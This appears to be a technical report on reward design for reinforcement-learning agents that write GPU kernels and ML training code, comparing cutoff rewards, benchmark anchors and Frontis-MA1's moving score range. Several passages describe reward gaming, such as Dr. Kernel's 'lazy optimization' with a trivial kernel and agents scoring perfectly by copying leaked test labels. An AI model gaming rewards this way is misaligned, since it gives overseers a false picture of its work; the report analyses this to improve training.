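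CUDA-L1's average speed-up over the default PyTorch code was 3.12×, but the median was only 1.42×. The largest was 120×, which alone contributes 0.48 to the average. Progress was still broad despite such outliers. The model beat the reference on 175 of the 250 tasks before reinforcement learning, 207 after ordinary GRPO, and 226 after Li and colleagues' own method, which also shows the model earlier kernels with their scores. The final system beat torch.compile on 203 tasks, or 81%, compared with 60% for the agent that Dai and colleagues trained on raw speed-up. These two percentages are not directly comparable because, as Dai and colleagues object, CUDA-L1 was trained on the same tasks it was tested on.

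*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a continuous reward doesn't guarantee continued effort. A correct kernel earned a reward of 1 plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3. During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The paper calls this "lazy optimization". In one example, the agent replaced a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch, so its own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time.

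Under that reward, a trivial kernel at 1× already earns 2 points, and reaching 1.2× adds only 0.2. On a single turn, an attempt at 1.2× therefore has to succeed 91% of the time to be worth the risk of earning nothing. This gives the agent much the same incentive to stop at 1× as a cutoff would, even though the reward doesn't set 1× as a target.

Liu, Xu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. Correcting the instability made training smoother but didn't raise the share of kernels above 1.2×. They then added a bonus equal to the fraction of GPU time spent in the agent's own kernels, and usually discarded training samples in which that fraction was small. The share above 1.2× rose substantially. If a 1.2× kernel accounts for 86% of GPU time, as in one of their better examples, the bonus lowers the success rate needed in the calculation above from 91% to about 65%. *daVinci-kernel*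 (2026) later used the same reward, including the bonus.

### Where an agent would stop

A simple model shows how strongly a cutoff should encourage an agent to stop. Let $x$ be the true improvement over torch.compile, in percentage points of runtime. The grader's timing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent earns 1 if the measured improvement is at least $c$. Each point of improvement costs the agent $k$, which may stand for turns used up or the risk of breaking the kernel. The expected payoff is

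$$U(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right) - kx$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At the best $x$, one more point of improvement raises the chance of passing by exactly what it costs. Writing $z = (x-c)/\sigma$, this condition is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2} = k$$

and solving for $z$ gives

$$z = \sqrt{-2\ln\left(k\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)}$$

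The equation also has a negative solution, but it is a minimum. The agent therefore aims for $c + z\sigma$, a safety margin of $z\sigma$ above the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 5 points, noise of $\sigma = 2$ points and $k = 0.05$ per point, $k\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$ is 0.251 and $z$ is 1.66, so the agent aims for 8.3 points and passes 95% of the time. The table shows results for different values of $\sigma$ and $k$.

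| Cost per point | Noise | Aim | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 8.3 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 9.7 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 11.5 | 99.9% |

Noise makes the agent aim somewhat higher, but even dividing the effort penalty by 50 raises its target only from 8.3 to 11.5 points. If the penalty exceeds about 0.12 per point, the agent gives up because passing is no longer worth the effort.

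A continuous normalized score could replace the cutoff, with torch.compile as its lower anchor and a result 50 points better as its upper anchor. The agent would then earn $1/50$, or 0.02, for each point. With 0.05 deducted per point, it would lose a net 0.03 on each one, so it would do nothing. The threshold works better here because it concentrates the reward in a narrow range. Near the cutoff, an extra point of improvement is worth up to 0.20, ten times as much as on the continuous scale.

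If the cost per point falls to 0.01, the order reverses. Each point then adds more to the continuous score than it costs, so the agent trained on that score continues to the upper anchor at 50 points, while the threshold agent still stops at 9.9. Lowering the upper anchor can have the same effect. With an anchor at 15 points, the continuous score rises by 0.067 per point, which exceeds the original cost of 0.05.

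### Linear pay and steady incentives

Economists have studied the same choice in pay contracts. In the standard model, an employer sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort, and output also depends on luck. According to *Incentives between firms and within*, James Mirrlees showed that a contract with only two wage levels can work almost perfectly in this model. The worker gets a very low wage if output falls below some cutoff and a high wage otherwise. The worker nearly always gets the high wage, and fear of the low one is enough to motivate effort.

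That result assumes the worker chooses an effort level once. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied a worker who acts repeatedly. For example, a salesperson who gets a bonus for selling 100 units in a year has no reason to sell more after reaching 100 in October, and no reason to keep trying if they have sold only 40 by mid-December. A fixed commission on each sale gives the same incentive every day, regardless of past sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that linear pay is optimal in their model, and they attribute this partly to the many ways a worker can exploit a complicated nonlinear scheme.

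A kernel-writing agent is like the salesperson because it times its code throughout the rollout and can tell whether it has passed. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, since it assumes that the worker dislikes effort and has a particular kind of risk aversion, and that the employer chooses the commission rate. If the rate is below the cost of effort, as with the rate of 0.02 and cost of 0.05 above, a linear scheme gives a steady incentive to do nothing.

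Whether a reward is linear also depends on the unit. Going from 1× to 2× speed saves 50% of the original runtime, while going from 2× to 4× saves only 25%. Measured as a speed-up, the second step is worth twice as much as the first, and on a logarithmic scale the two are equal. Incentives stay steady only on a scale where each unit takes about the same effort. If each doubling of speed is about equally hard, that scale is logarithmic, which may partly explain why the logarithmic scale did best in *DRTriton*'s comparison.

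### Why CUDA Agent went past 5%

CUDA Agent's average speed-up of 2.11× means its kernels took about 53% less time than torch.compile's. In the stopping model, with timing noise of two points, an agent rewarded for passing a 5% cutoff would aim that high only if effort carried almost no penalty. Even on Level 3, where gains were smallest, the average speed-up was 1.52×, or 34% less time. Dai and colleagues scored the fastest kernel from each run, not necessarily the last, which raises the averages somewhat but can hardly explain why they are so far above the cutoff.

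The instructions are one possible reason, though the full version makes a 5% speedup over torch.compile only the minimum and tells the agent to "keep pushing for better performance". It allots one or two iterations to reaching the minimum and the next three to five to getting as much speed as possible. Dai and colleagues' summary can sound like an order to stop at 5%, because it says only that the agent repeats its work until its code is at least that much faster. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were not trained on this reward, averaged 1.46× and 1.42× with the same tools and instructions, so models can go well past 5% without being rewarded for it.

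The agent may also have had little to lose by continuing to work. The reward has no penalty for time or turns, and training did not discount later rewards. An agent could protect a passing kernel by keeping a copy, as with a silver submission in SandMLE. If extra effort carries no penalty, the reward gives the agent no reason to stop at the cutoff or to continue past it, so its behaviour there would come from the instructions and from habits it had already learned.

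Kernel improvements also tend to come in large steps. An agent that notices a full matrix multiplication is unnecessary has no simple way to gain exactly 5% from that insight. The same model has to handle every task, and beating torch.compile by 5% on a hard task may take every technique it knows. Those techniques would give far larger gains on an easy task.

Dai and colleagues tested none of these explanations. They could test the first by removing the instructions' encouragement to keep going, and the second by adding a small penalty per turn. Recording how fast each kernel was when it first passed the 5% mark would help test the third, because large steps would put many kernels far beyond the cutoff at that point. To test the fourth, they could train on easy tasks alone and see whether the speed-ups shrink.

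The reward could limit progress later in training. By the end, CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks. If its success rate on the training tasks was similar, nearly every rollout earned the top reward, which left little signal for further improvement. A third cutoff, say at twice the speed of torch.compile, would restore some of that signal.

### Evidence of early stopping

No published experiment appears to have varied the stated target of a kernel-writing agent and recorded when it stopped. The closest observation is in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), where a language model chooses transformations to make program loops run faster. The model is told to stop when it sees no promising transformation left, but it often stopped too early, either after a large speed-up or after repeated failures. The paper attributes the first case to conservatism, since another change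 might undo the gain, and its software can prompt the model to continue. The set-up had no target or cutoff, so the result shows that models sometimes stop after a success, but not that a cutoff causes them to stop.

There is also some evidence that models follow stated stopping rules poorly. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that answer questions using a search tool. When the instructions included a rule for when to stop searching, two of the four models followed it in part, and the other two answered early whatever they had found. The two that partly followed the rule scored 0.09 and 0.08 on the paper's measure of how closely stopping tracked the evidence, compared with 0.37 and 0.33 when software enforced the rule. These were fairly small models doing a different kind of task, but a "minimum of 5%" in the instructions may likewise affect when an agent stops less than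 its wording suggests.

An agent that stops at its first success can miss more than the next small gain. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a search in which agents may build on any correct kernel found so far, even a slow one, because a new structure can be slower at first and still lead to something better. On one task, the best kernel went from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline's speed over 270 steps, although 76 of those steps brought no improvement or made the code slower. The reward is the average speed-up, with no upper limit. The developers chose it over the benchmark's own score because that score flattens out at high speed-ups.

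## AI4AI-Bench and the choice of anchors

Researchers who train kernel-writing agents measure every task in the same unit, runtime. Most research benchmarks mix units, so their developers need anchors for each task before they can average or compare results across tasks. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents a scale built on such anchors and argues that it would suit reinforcement learning.

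Each of the benchmark's ten tasks is a frozen research repository containing the code for a published training method. The methods include supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and pruning, which removes weights from a trained model. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training algorithm. It can test ideas as often as it likes on a proxy metric that takes little compute, but it submits only source code. The code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent can't access scores the resulting model. The baseline is the repository's original code, run and scored in the same way.

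This protocol prevents the agent from repeatedly submitting to the final grader and keeping the luckiest result, which may have been possible in SandMLE. Some overfitting is still possible because some proxies share data with the final test. In the reward-model training task, the agent can see 512 of the 2,985 test pairs.

### A scale in two pieces

Chi and colleagues argue that checking whether a submission beats the baseline gives only one bit of information. This would be a sparse training reward, because a near miss and a complete failure would both earn zero. Their alternative has three anchors. A model with no information about the task scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible value of the metric scores 1.

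Let $\varphi(x)$ be the raw score $x$ in a suitable unit, arranged so that higher is better. Let $\varphi_\perp$, $\varphi_b$ and $\varphi^*$ be the values for the uninformative model, the baseline and the optimum. The score is

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_\perp}{\varphi_b-\varphi_\perp} & \text{if } \varphi(x) \le \varphi_b \\[2ex] 0.1 + 0.9\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_b}{\varphi^*-\varphi_b} & \text{if } \varphi(x) > \varphi_b \end{cases}$$

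Chi and colleagues clip the result to the range from 0 to 1 and give 0 to a submission that produces no model.

In the distillation task, a small model learns from a larger one, and the metric is the share of competition maths problems the small model solves. The baseline is 0.436. A submission with a share of 0.449 scores $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.013/0.564 \approx 0.121$, and one with a share of 0.392 scores $0.1 \times 0.392/0.436 \approx 0.090$.

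On this task the scale is seven times as steep above the baseline as below it, which encourages risk. Suppose an agent is at the baseline and considers a change that will either raise or lower the solve rate by 0.02. On a linear scale the change needs a 50% chance of success to be worth making, but here it needs only 13%. If failure would instead leave the agent with no model, the change needs a 76% chance of success. A threshold reward for beating the baseline would make either change worth trying at any chance of success.

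The bend does not affect plain GRPO when every submission in a group produces a model on the same side of the baseline, because the scale is then linear in $\varphi$.

### Why perplexity needs a logarithm

For most tasks $\varphi$ is just the raw score, with its sign flipped if lower is better. The exception is the pruning task, whose metric is perplexity. A language model with a perplexity of 50 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely words at each step, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The repository's own recipe leaves the pruned model at 53.4, and one submission brought it down to 16.2. On the raw scale, the submission closed

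$$\frac{53.4 - 16.2}{53.4 - 1} = 71\%$$

of the distance to the optimum. On a logarithmic scale it closed

$$\frac{\ln 53.4 - \ln 16.2}{\ln 53.4 - \ln 1} = \frac{3.98 - 2.79}{3.98} = 30\%$$

Chi and colleagues use the logarithm because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, the loss language models are normally trained to reduce. Using the logarithm lowers the submission's score from 0.74 to 0.37. Each halving of perplexity covers 17% of the distance from 53.4 to 1 on the logarithmic scale, whereas on the raw scale the first halving from 53.4 covers 51% and halving from 2 to 1 covers 2%.

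Unlike a change of anchors, taking the logarithm of perplexity changes GRPO's advantages. Four of the benchmark's pruning submissions had perplexities of 51.0, 29.2, 16.2 and 13.0. If these were the rollouts in one group, their advantages would be −1.58, −0.12, 0.75 and 0.96 on the raw scale, and −1.44, −0.39, 0.71 and 1.12 on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm roughly doubles the gap between the two best submissions, so training would put more weight on the last improvement, from 16.2 to 13.0, which was probably the hardest.

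Using a logarithm doesn't determine where the lower anchor should be. Chi and colleagues describe the floor for likelihood metrics as a model that assigns every outcome the same probability, which would have a finite perplexity. But their list of anchors sets the floor at infinity, which makes the formula for scores below the baseline undefined. The published scores below the baseline on the pruning task and one other task fit a different rule, 0.1 times the baseline divided by the result.

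The upper anchor, a perplexity of 1, is well defined but unreachable, since no model can predict every word of an encyclopedia article with certainty. A pruned model would do well just to match the model it came from. If the unpruned model had a perplexity of 11 and that were the upper anchor, the best submission, at 13.0, would have closed 89% of the distance between the anchors instead of 36%.

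### Results on the ten tasks

Chi and colleagues tested six systems, each combining a model with its agent software. They varied how much reasoning the model did, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166, and the best system, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the baseline's 0.1, including 19 that produced no model.

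The scores look low partly because the upper anchors are so demanding. The mean also depends heavily on Sokoban, a task that agents could solve completely. Sokoban contributed about a fifth of all the points in the study, and without it the mean would be about 0.15.

The table counts the 29 attempts on each of four tasks.

| Task | Beat the baseline | Worked but fell short | No model | Scores of those that beat it |
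|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0.117–0.143 |
| Pruning | 27 | 1 | 1 | 0.110–0.420 |
| Sokoban | 17 | 6 | 6 | 0.115–1.000 |
| Distillation | 5 | 20 | 4 | 0.102–0.121 |

A threshold reward for beating the baseline would ignore the size of each win. Perplexities of 51.0 and 13.0 in the pruning task would receive the same reward, as would Sokoban solve rates of 18.4% and 100%, against a baseline of 17.0%. The threshold would also give the 20 distillation submissions that fell short of the baseline the same zero as the four that produced no model.

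Chi and colleagues expect most submissions to fall short on most tasks. That isn't what happened. On six of the ten tasks, more than half the configurations beat the baseline. In weight averaging, where the agent combines 72 finished models into one, a yes-or-no reward would be sparse because nearly everyone passes. (These attempts came from several different models, so they only hint at the pass rates that a single model would have in training.)

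The continuous scale recovers only limited information about the near misses. The 20 distillation submissions that fell short all scored between 0.090 and 0.100, so they differ little from each other compared with the gap between them and a missing model. On that task, the lower piece of the scale mostly gives credit for submitting a valid model. If a group contained only such near misses, GRPO would scale their differences, including any noise, up to the same spread as in a more varied group.

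Noise also affects the five wins on distillation. The evaluator samples 32 answers to each of 60 problems, and sampling alone can produce a standard error of up to 0.011. Four of the five wins were by 0.007 or less. A yes-or-no reward would give each of them full credit, while the two-piece scale gives them at most 0.011 more than the baseline.

### Rewarding a change of method

Rewarding the size of an improvement matters most if large improvements come from a different kind of work than small ones. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the run was executed, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 also changed how the model learns, such as its loss function or training data. Those 122 had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, and the standard error of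 the difference was 0.022. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reward based on the size of the improvement would probably encourage agents to try new methods more than a reward for any improvement would.

It would also encourage shortcuts. The Sokoban repository uses GRPO, but the agents that reached a perfect score replaced it with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled every step with its optimal move and trained the model to copy those moves. The instructions allowed this, and Chi and colleagues correctly count it as a change to how the model learns. But imitation of this kind needs a source of optimal moves, which most problems don't have. A full score on this task is therefore weak evidence that the agent found a better training algorithm for general use.

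Chi and colleagues used the scale only to evaluate existing systems, not to train agents, so training on it has not been shown to produce better agents than a reward for beating the baseline. Testing this would require a lot of compute. One rollout can take 16 GPU-hours, four for the agent and 12 for the final run, so a GRPO group of eight could take 128.

### Four other choices of anchor

Averaging scores in different units was a problem before research agents existed. In 2012, "The Arcade Learning Environment", which describes a collection of Atari games for testing AI agents, proposed rescaling each game's score with reference scores, or anchors, such as the score of a player who presses buttons at random. Four recent research benchmarks rescale scores in a similar way, with different anchors.

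*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides the improvement over a baseline by the full theoretical range of the metric, which is 1 for accuracy. It sets every result below the baseline to 0.

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions from machine learning conferences. The baseline scores 0 and the top human entry scores 100, with no clipping at either end. This is the normalized formula from the start of the report. RE-Bench also uses it, with an expert-written solution as the upper anchor.

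Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, give 0 to the worst run by any agent they tested and 1 to the best published result. Between the anchors they use the logarithm of the distance to the optimum:

$$\varphi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\text{opt}}|$$

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 accuracy then counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999, because each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. The logarithm of a distance to the optimum diverges at the optimum, unlike the logarithm of perplexity in AI4AI-Bench, which stays finite.

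Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, assign 0 to the score of a trivial policy, such as a random guess or a default recipe, and 1 to the best result known to be attainable, with a linear scale between them. They fix both anchors when they build each task instance.

The table applies all five scales to an invented task. Random guessing and the worst observed run both get 0.50 accuracy, the baseline gets 0.80, and the best known result is 0.90. MLRC-BENCH scores are divided by 100.

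| Accuracy | AI4AI-Bench | FML-bench | MLRC-BENCH | AIRS-Bench | Apodex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.99 | 3.86 | 1.00 |

The Apodex column assumes clipping at 1. Wang and colleagues say every outcome lies between 0 and 1, which implies clipping at both ends.

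### Below the lower anchor

FML-bench's clamp makes the reward continuous for submissions that beat the baseline and constant for the rest, so a group in which no submission beats the baseline gives no signal. Applied to the AI4AI-Bench results, the clamp would have erased the differences among the 105 submissions that worked but did not beat the baseline, and between those submissions and the 19 missing models.

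Without the clamp, one bad result can outweigh all the others. On MLRC-BENCH, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.9 on recovering hidden backdoor triggers, the best of any model. But it scored −94.7 on machine unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen data without harming its other abilities. Its average over the seven tasks was −5.2, the lowest of the five models. If Zhang and colleagues had set negative scores to 0, it would have averaged 9.0 and come second, just behind the leader's 9.5.

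*NatureBench* (2026), which compares coding agents with published results on 90 scientific tasks, reports the same effect. A few extremely negative scores pull every agent's mean far below its median. Its average over all tasks counts a missing result as −1, so a valid result that scores below −1 counts for less than no result. Used as a reward, this scoring would discourage the agent from submitting poor work, which might be its only route to better work.

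AI4AI-Bench sets its minimum score of 0 at the performance of an uninformative model instead of the baseline. A model that falls just short of the baseline can therefore still earn a positive score, and even a very bad model scores no lower than 0. One reward model agreed with human preferences on 38.3% of test pairs, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and scored 0, the same as a missing model.

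The worst run in the original AIRS-Bench study sets the lower anchor, so no run in that study could fall below it. A later run could, and recalculating the anchor would then change everyone's score. In the invented task, an agent with 0.80 accuracy scores 0.57 when the worst run has 0.50 accuracy. If another agent then reached only 0.30 accuracy, the first agent's score would rise to 0.64 although its work hadn't changed. Developers who trained on this scale would need to freeze the lower anchor or accept a reward that shifts as new runs arrive. Lupidi and colleagues also give invalid submissions a score of 0, so the worst valid run earns no credit for being valid.

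### Above the upper anchor

On AIRS-Bench, a result that beats the published one scores above 1, and a perfect result gets an infinite score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who ran AIRA2 on the benchmark, attribute these infinite scores mostly to unfair solutions. On a hard research task, an accuracy of exactly 1 is more likely to come from leaked test labels than from a legitimate solution.

Even a result just short of perfect can distort training. Suppose that the four accuracies in the table come from one GRPO group, and that the agent got 0.999 by copying labels. On the AIRS-Bench scale, the copied result has an advantage of 1.69 and the legitimate result of 0.92 has an advantage of −0.25, so training would discourage the legitimate result even though it beats the best published one. On the AI4AI-Bench scale, the advantages are 1.41 for the copied result and 0.45 for the legitimate one.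 With Apodex's clipping, both are 0.86.

Clipping the reward at the best known result, however, means that an agent gets no extra reward for honestly beating that result. This is an odd choice for Apodex, which aims to encourage discovery. Wang and colleagues deal with cheating separately, through checks that void an attempt. In a data-curation task, for example, an attempt fails if too much of the hidden test text appears in the training data. If such checks were reliable, there would be less need for a low ceiling.

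AI4AI-Bench and FML-bench avoid the question by using the theoretical optimum, which no valid result can exceed. But FML-bench doesn't divide an agent's improvement by the distance from the baseline to the optimum, so an agent that starts at 0.80 can score at most 0.20, and one that starts at 0.95 can score at most 0.05. Tasks with strong baselines therefore have little effect on an average, or on training without per-group division. Zou and colleagues also report how often each agent beats the others on the same task. This measure depends only on rank, so the choice of scale doesn't affect it.

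Scores on AIRS-Bench have risen quickly. The best agent in February 2026 averaged 0.402. In August, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues raised another agent's average from 0.684 to 0.729 by predicting which experiments were worth running (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). The two papers' figures are comparable only if both used the same worst runs as anchors.

### When the anchors are close together

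A baseline can be nearly as good as the best human result. If the best known result in the invented task were 0.81 instead of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.92 would score 12 on MLRC-BENCH's scale (after division by 100) and 0.70 would score −10. Each percentage point of accuracy would change the reward by a whole unit.

Scores on the other scales would change much less. AIRS-Bench and Apodex measure from a worst run or a trivial policy, which is usually far below the best known result. On AIRS-Bench, the score for a result of 0.92 would rise from 1.14 to 1.89. On Apodex, it would stay at 1. Scores on FML-bench and AI4AI-Bench wouldn't change, because neither uses the best known result.

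AI4AI-Bench has a similar problem when the baseline is near the optimum. With a baseline of 0.99 accuracy, an improvement to 0.995 would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.55. The clip limits the score to 1, so such a task can't dominate the others as it could on an unbounded scale, but a gain of half a percentage point may be within the noise of retraining. FML-bench would score the same improvement as 0.005.

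When Foster and colleagues tested how well a model could pick the better of two candidate solutions, they discarded pairs whose normalized scores differed by less than 0.01, because run-to-run noise could explain the difference. A training reward could also treat scores within 0.01 of each other as equal. This would keep GRPO from scaling small chance differences up into full-sized advantages. The right tolerance would differ between tasks, though, and the developer would have to estimate it by repeating some runs.

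## Frontis-MA1 and a score range that moves with the agent

Developers usually fix a task's anchors before training starts. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), published in July by Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes an agent whose anchors move during training with the scores of its own programs. The agent is a 35-billion-parameter language model, also called Frontis-MA1, that writes machine learning programs. It can draft a new program, improve a working one, debug a broken one or combine two. A separate search program chooses the operation and the earlier programs to work from.

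The developers built 5,758 executable tasks, mostly from Kaggle datasets and competitions, and excluded competitions that overlap with MLE-bench. The model first learned to imitate 26,259 examples, nearly all written by a stronger model, GLM-4.7, and filtered by running them. It then trained with reinforcement learning, writing 16 programs per prompt. This second stage uses the moving score range.

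### How the range moves

Each program's reward is

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{z-W}{B-W},\ 0,\ 1\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $z$ is the raw score, with its sign flipped if lower is better, and $W$ and $B$ are the worst and best scores in the range. The exponent $\alpha$ is positive, and the examples below set it to 1.

A fixed range sets $B$ to the theoretical maximum or the top leaderboard score, whichever is higher, and $W$ to the corresponding minimum. For accuracy, $B$ is usually 1 and $W$ is usually 0. If an agent's working programs all score between 0.80 and 0.84, their rewards differ by at most 0.04, even though that gap may separate a routine solution from an excellent one.

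The moving version sorts the scores of earlier successful programs on the task together with those of the current group, from the best, $x_{(1)}$, downwards. With $K$ scores available and $m = \min(16, K)$, it sets

$$B = x_{(1)}, \qquad W = x_{(m)} - 0.25\,\big(x_{(1)} - x_{(m)}\big)$$

The upper end is therefore the best score so far, and the lower end is a little below the 16th best, or below the worst if there are fewer than 16 scores. If this range extends past the task's fixed limits, the developers clip it to those limits.

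Suppose the best score so far is 0.84 and the 16th best is 0.80. The gap is 0.04, so the lower end is $0.80 - 0.01 = 0.79$. A program that scores 0.83 earns $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$, and one that scores 0.78 earns nothing. The 16th-best score always earns 0.2, unless the fixed limits change the range. A new record counts towards the range immediately and earns 1, whereas a fixed ceiling would give it the same reward as the old record.

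The table compares the two ranges for a group of four programs, assuming that a crash earns 0.

| Program | Reward, fixed range | GRPO advantage | Reward, moving range | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.65 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.43 |

With the fixed range, GRPO mostly teaches the agent to avoid crashing, while the moving range also teaches it to prefer a score of 0.84 to 0.80. The ranges have different effects here because one program crashed. If all four programs had worked and scored inside both ranges, only the anchors would differ, and GRPO's advantages would be identical.

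### Weighting the best rollouts

Frontis-MA1 replaces GRPO's advantage with an "entropic" one, which gives most of the positive signal to the best programs in a group. The calculation has three steps.

First, each program gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Subtracting the group's highest reward keeps the numbers manageable:

$$e_i = \exp\big(\beta\,(r_i - r_{\max})\big)$$

The best program has a weight of 1 and the others have less. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights fall off faster.

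Second, the software searches for the $\beta$ that gives the weights a fixed degree of concentration. Dividing each weight by their sum gives shares $q_i$, and the condition is

$$\sum_i q_i \ln (K q_i) = \ln 2$$

where $K$ is now the number of programs in the group. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and equal shares, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A value of $\ln 2$ means that the weights are as concentrated as an equal split among half the group.

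Third, the advantage compares each program's weight with the average weight of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{e_i}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_j} - 1$$

With the moving range, $\beta$ is about 3.8 for the group above, and the weights are 1, 0.22, 0.048 and 0.023. The best program has 10.3 times the average weight of the other three, so its advantage is 9.3.

| Program | Entropic advantage, fixed range | Entropic advantage, moving range |
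|---|---|---|
| Crash | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| 0.80 | −0.83 | −0.88 |
| 0.82 | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| 0.84 | 7.93 | 9.32 |

GRPO encourages the program at 0.82, but the entropic advantage discourages it because it came second. The two entropic columns are also much closer to each other than the two GRPO columns. The entropic advantage can pick out the best program even when the fixed range compresses the working programs into a band of 0.04, so the two changes have partly the same effect.

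### From the average to the maximum

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. The entropic objective replaces the average with

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward of a rollout and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains, this approaches the average reward when $\beta$ is close to zero and the maximum when $\beta$ is very large.

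In the earlier insult-task example, a safe method always scores 0.80, while a risky one reaches 0.84 one time in five but averages 0.728. At $\beta = 2$, the risky method's value under the entropic objective is 0.731, still well below the safe method's 0.80. The risky method overtakes the safe one only when $\beta$ exceeds about 40.

The reward's scale therefore matters when $\beta$ is fixed. If the developer wrote the same scores as percentages and kept $\beta = 2$, the risky method would be worth 83.2 and the safe one 80, which would reverse the agent's preference. A change of units cannot do this under GRPO.

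Frontis-MA1 avoids this dependence by solving for $\beta$ again in every group. If every reward becomes $ar + b$, with $a$ positive, the shift $b$ cancels when the software subtracts the highest reward, and the new value $\beta/a$ gives the same weights. A linear change to all the rewards therefore cancels here too. The moving range can affect training only through clipping at the lower end, an exponent other than 1, and the distance between working programs and those with a fixed reward, such as crashes.

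The fixed concentration also makes the method even more sensitive to luck than GRPO. If 15 programs in a group of 16 tie and the other scores higher by any amount, its advantage is 13.3, compared with 3.9 under GRPO.

If more than half the group ties for first place, no $\beta$ can concentrate the weights enough. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* is therefore slightly too strong in claiming that a suitable $\beta$ exists whenever the rewards are not all equal. Frontis-MA1 caps its search for $\beta$ at a million, which in effect splits the weight equally among the leaders when there is such a tie.

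### Learning to Discover at Test Time

The Frontis-MA1 developers took the entropic advantage from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026). That paper's method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. The output is the best solution found, and the model isn't needed afterwards, so its average performance is irrelevant. The paper also cites concurrent work that used the same objective with yes-or-no rewards and a constant $\beta$.

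The Frontis-MA1 paper gives the example of a GPU kernel whose best known runtime is 2,000 microseconds. Reaching 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but it would barely change a reward based on inverse runtime. An agent trained to maximize average reward can then settle on safe solutions. A constant $\beta$ was hard to choose because a large value made early training unstable, while a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements became tiny. The paper therefore adapts $\beta$ to each group.

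They tested these choices on one kernel-writing competition, with 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps. "Reuse" in the table means the agent starts from earlier solutions, chosen by a rule that favours good ones but also picks neglected ones.

| Training objective | Reuse | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, constant $\beta$ | Yes | 1,484 |
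| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. With reuse, the adaptive entropic objective gave a runtime 39% lower than training on the average, which did little better than no training. Without reuse, the objectives differed by 1%. Each row is a single run on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

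Frontis-MA1 has a somewhat different aim, because its developers keep the model and use it on new tasks. They argue that the best result still matters most, since the search calls the model many times and submits only the best program. They mention hundreds or thousands of calls, but in their efficiency test the search evaluated 3,004 programs over 66 runs, or about 46 per run. With so few attempts, crashes use up a noticeable share of them, so reliability matters more than in TTT-Discover.

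### Results and possible causes

The developers tested the trained model and its starting point, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench-Lite. Both used the OpenMLE-Evo search system, with 12 hours per task on one consumer GPU. They repeated the comparison with an older 30-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over three runs and includes GLM-4.7, which wrote most of the examples for imitation.

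| Model | Valid submissions (of 22) | Any medal | HumanRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | 19.67 | 39.39% | 0.5828 |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | 21.67 | 60.61% | 0.7647 |
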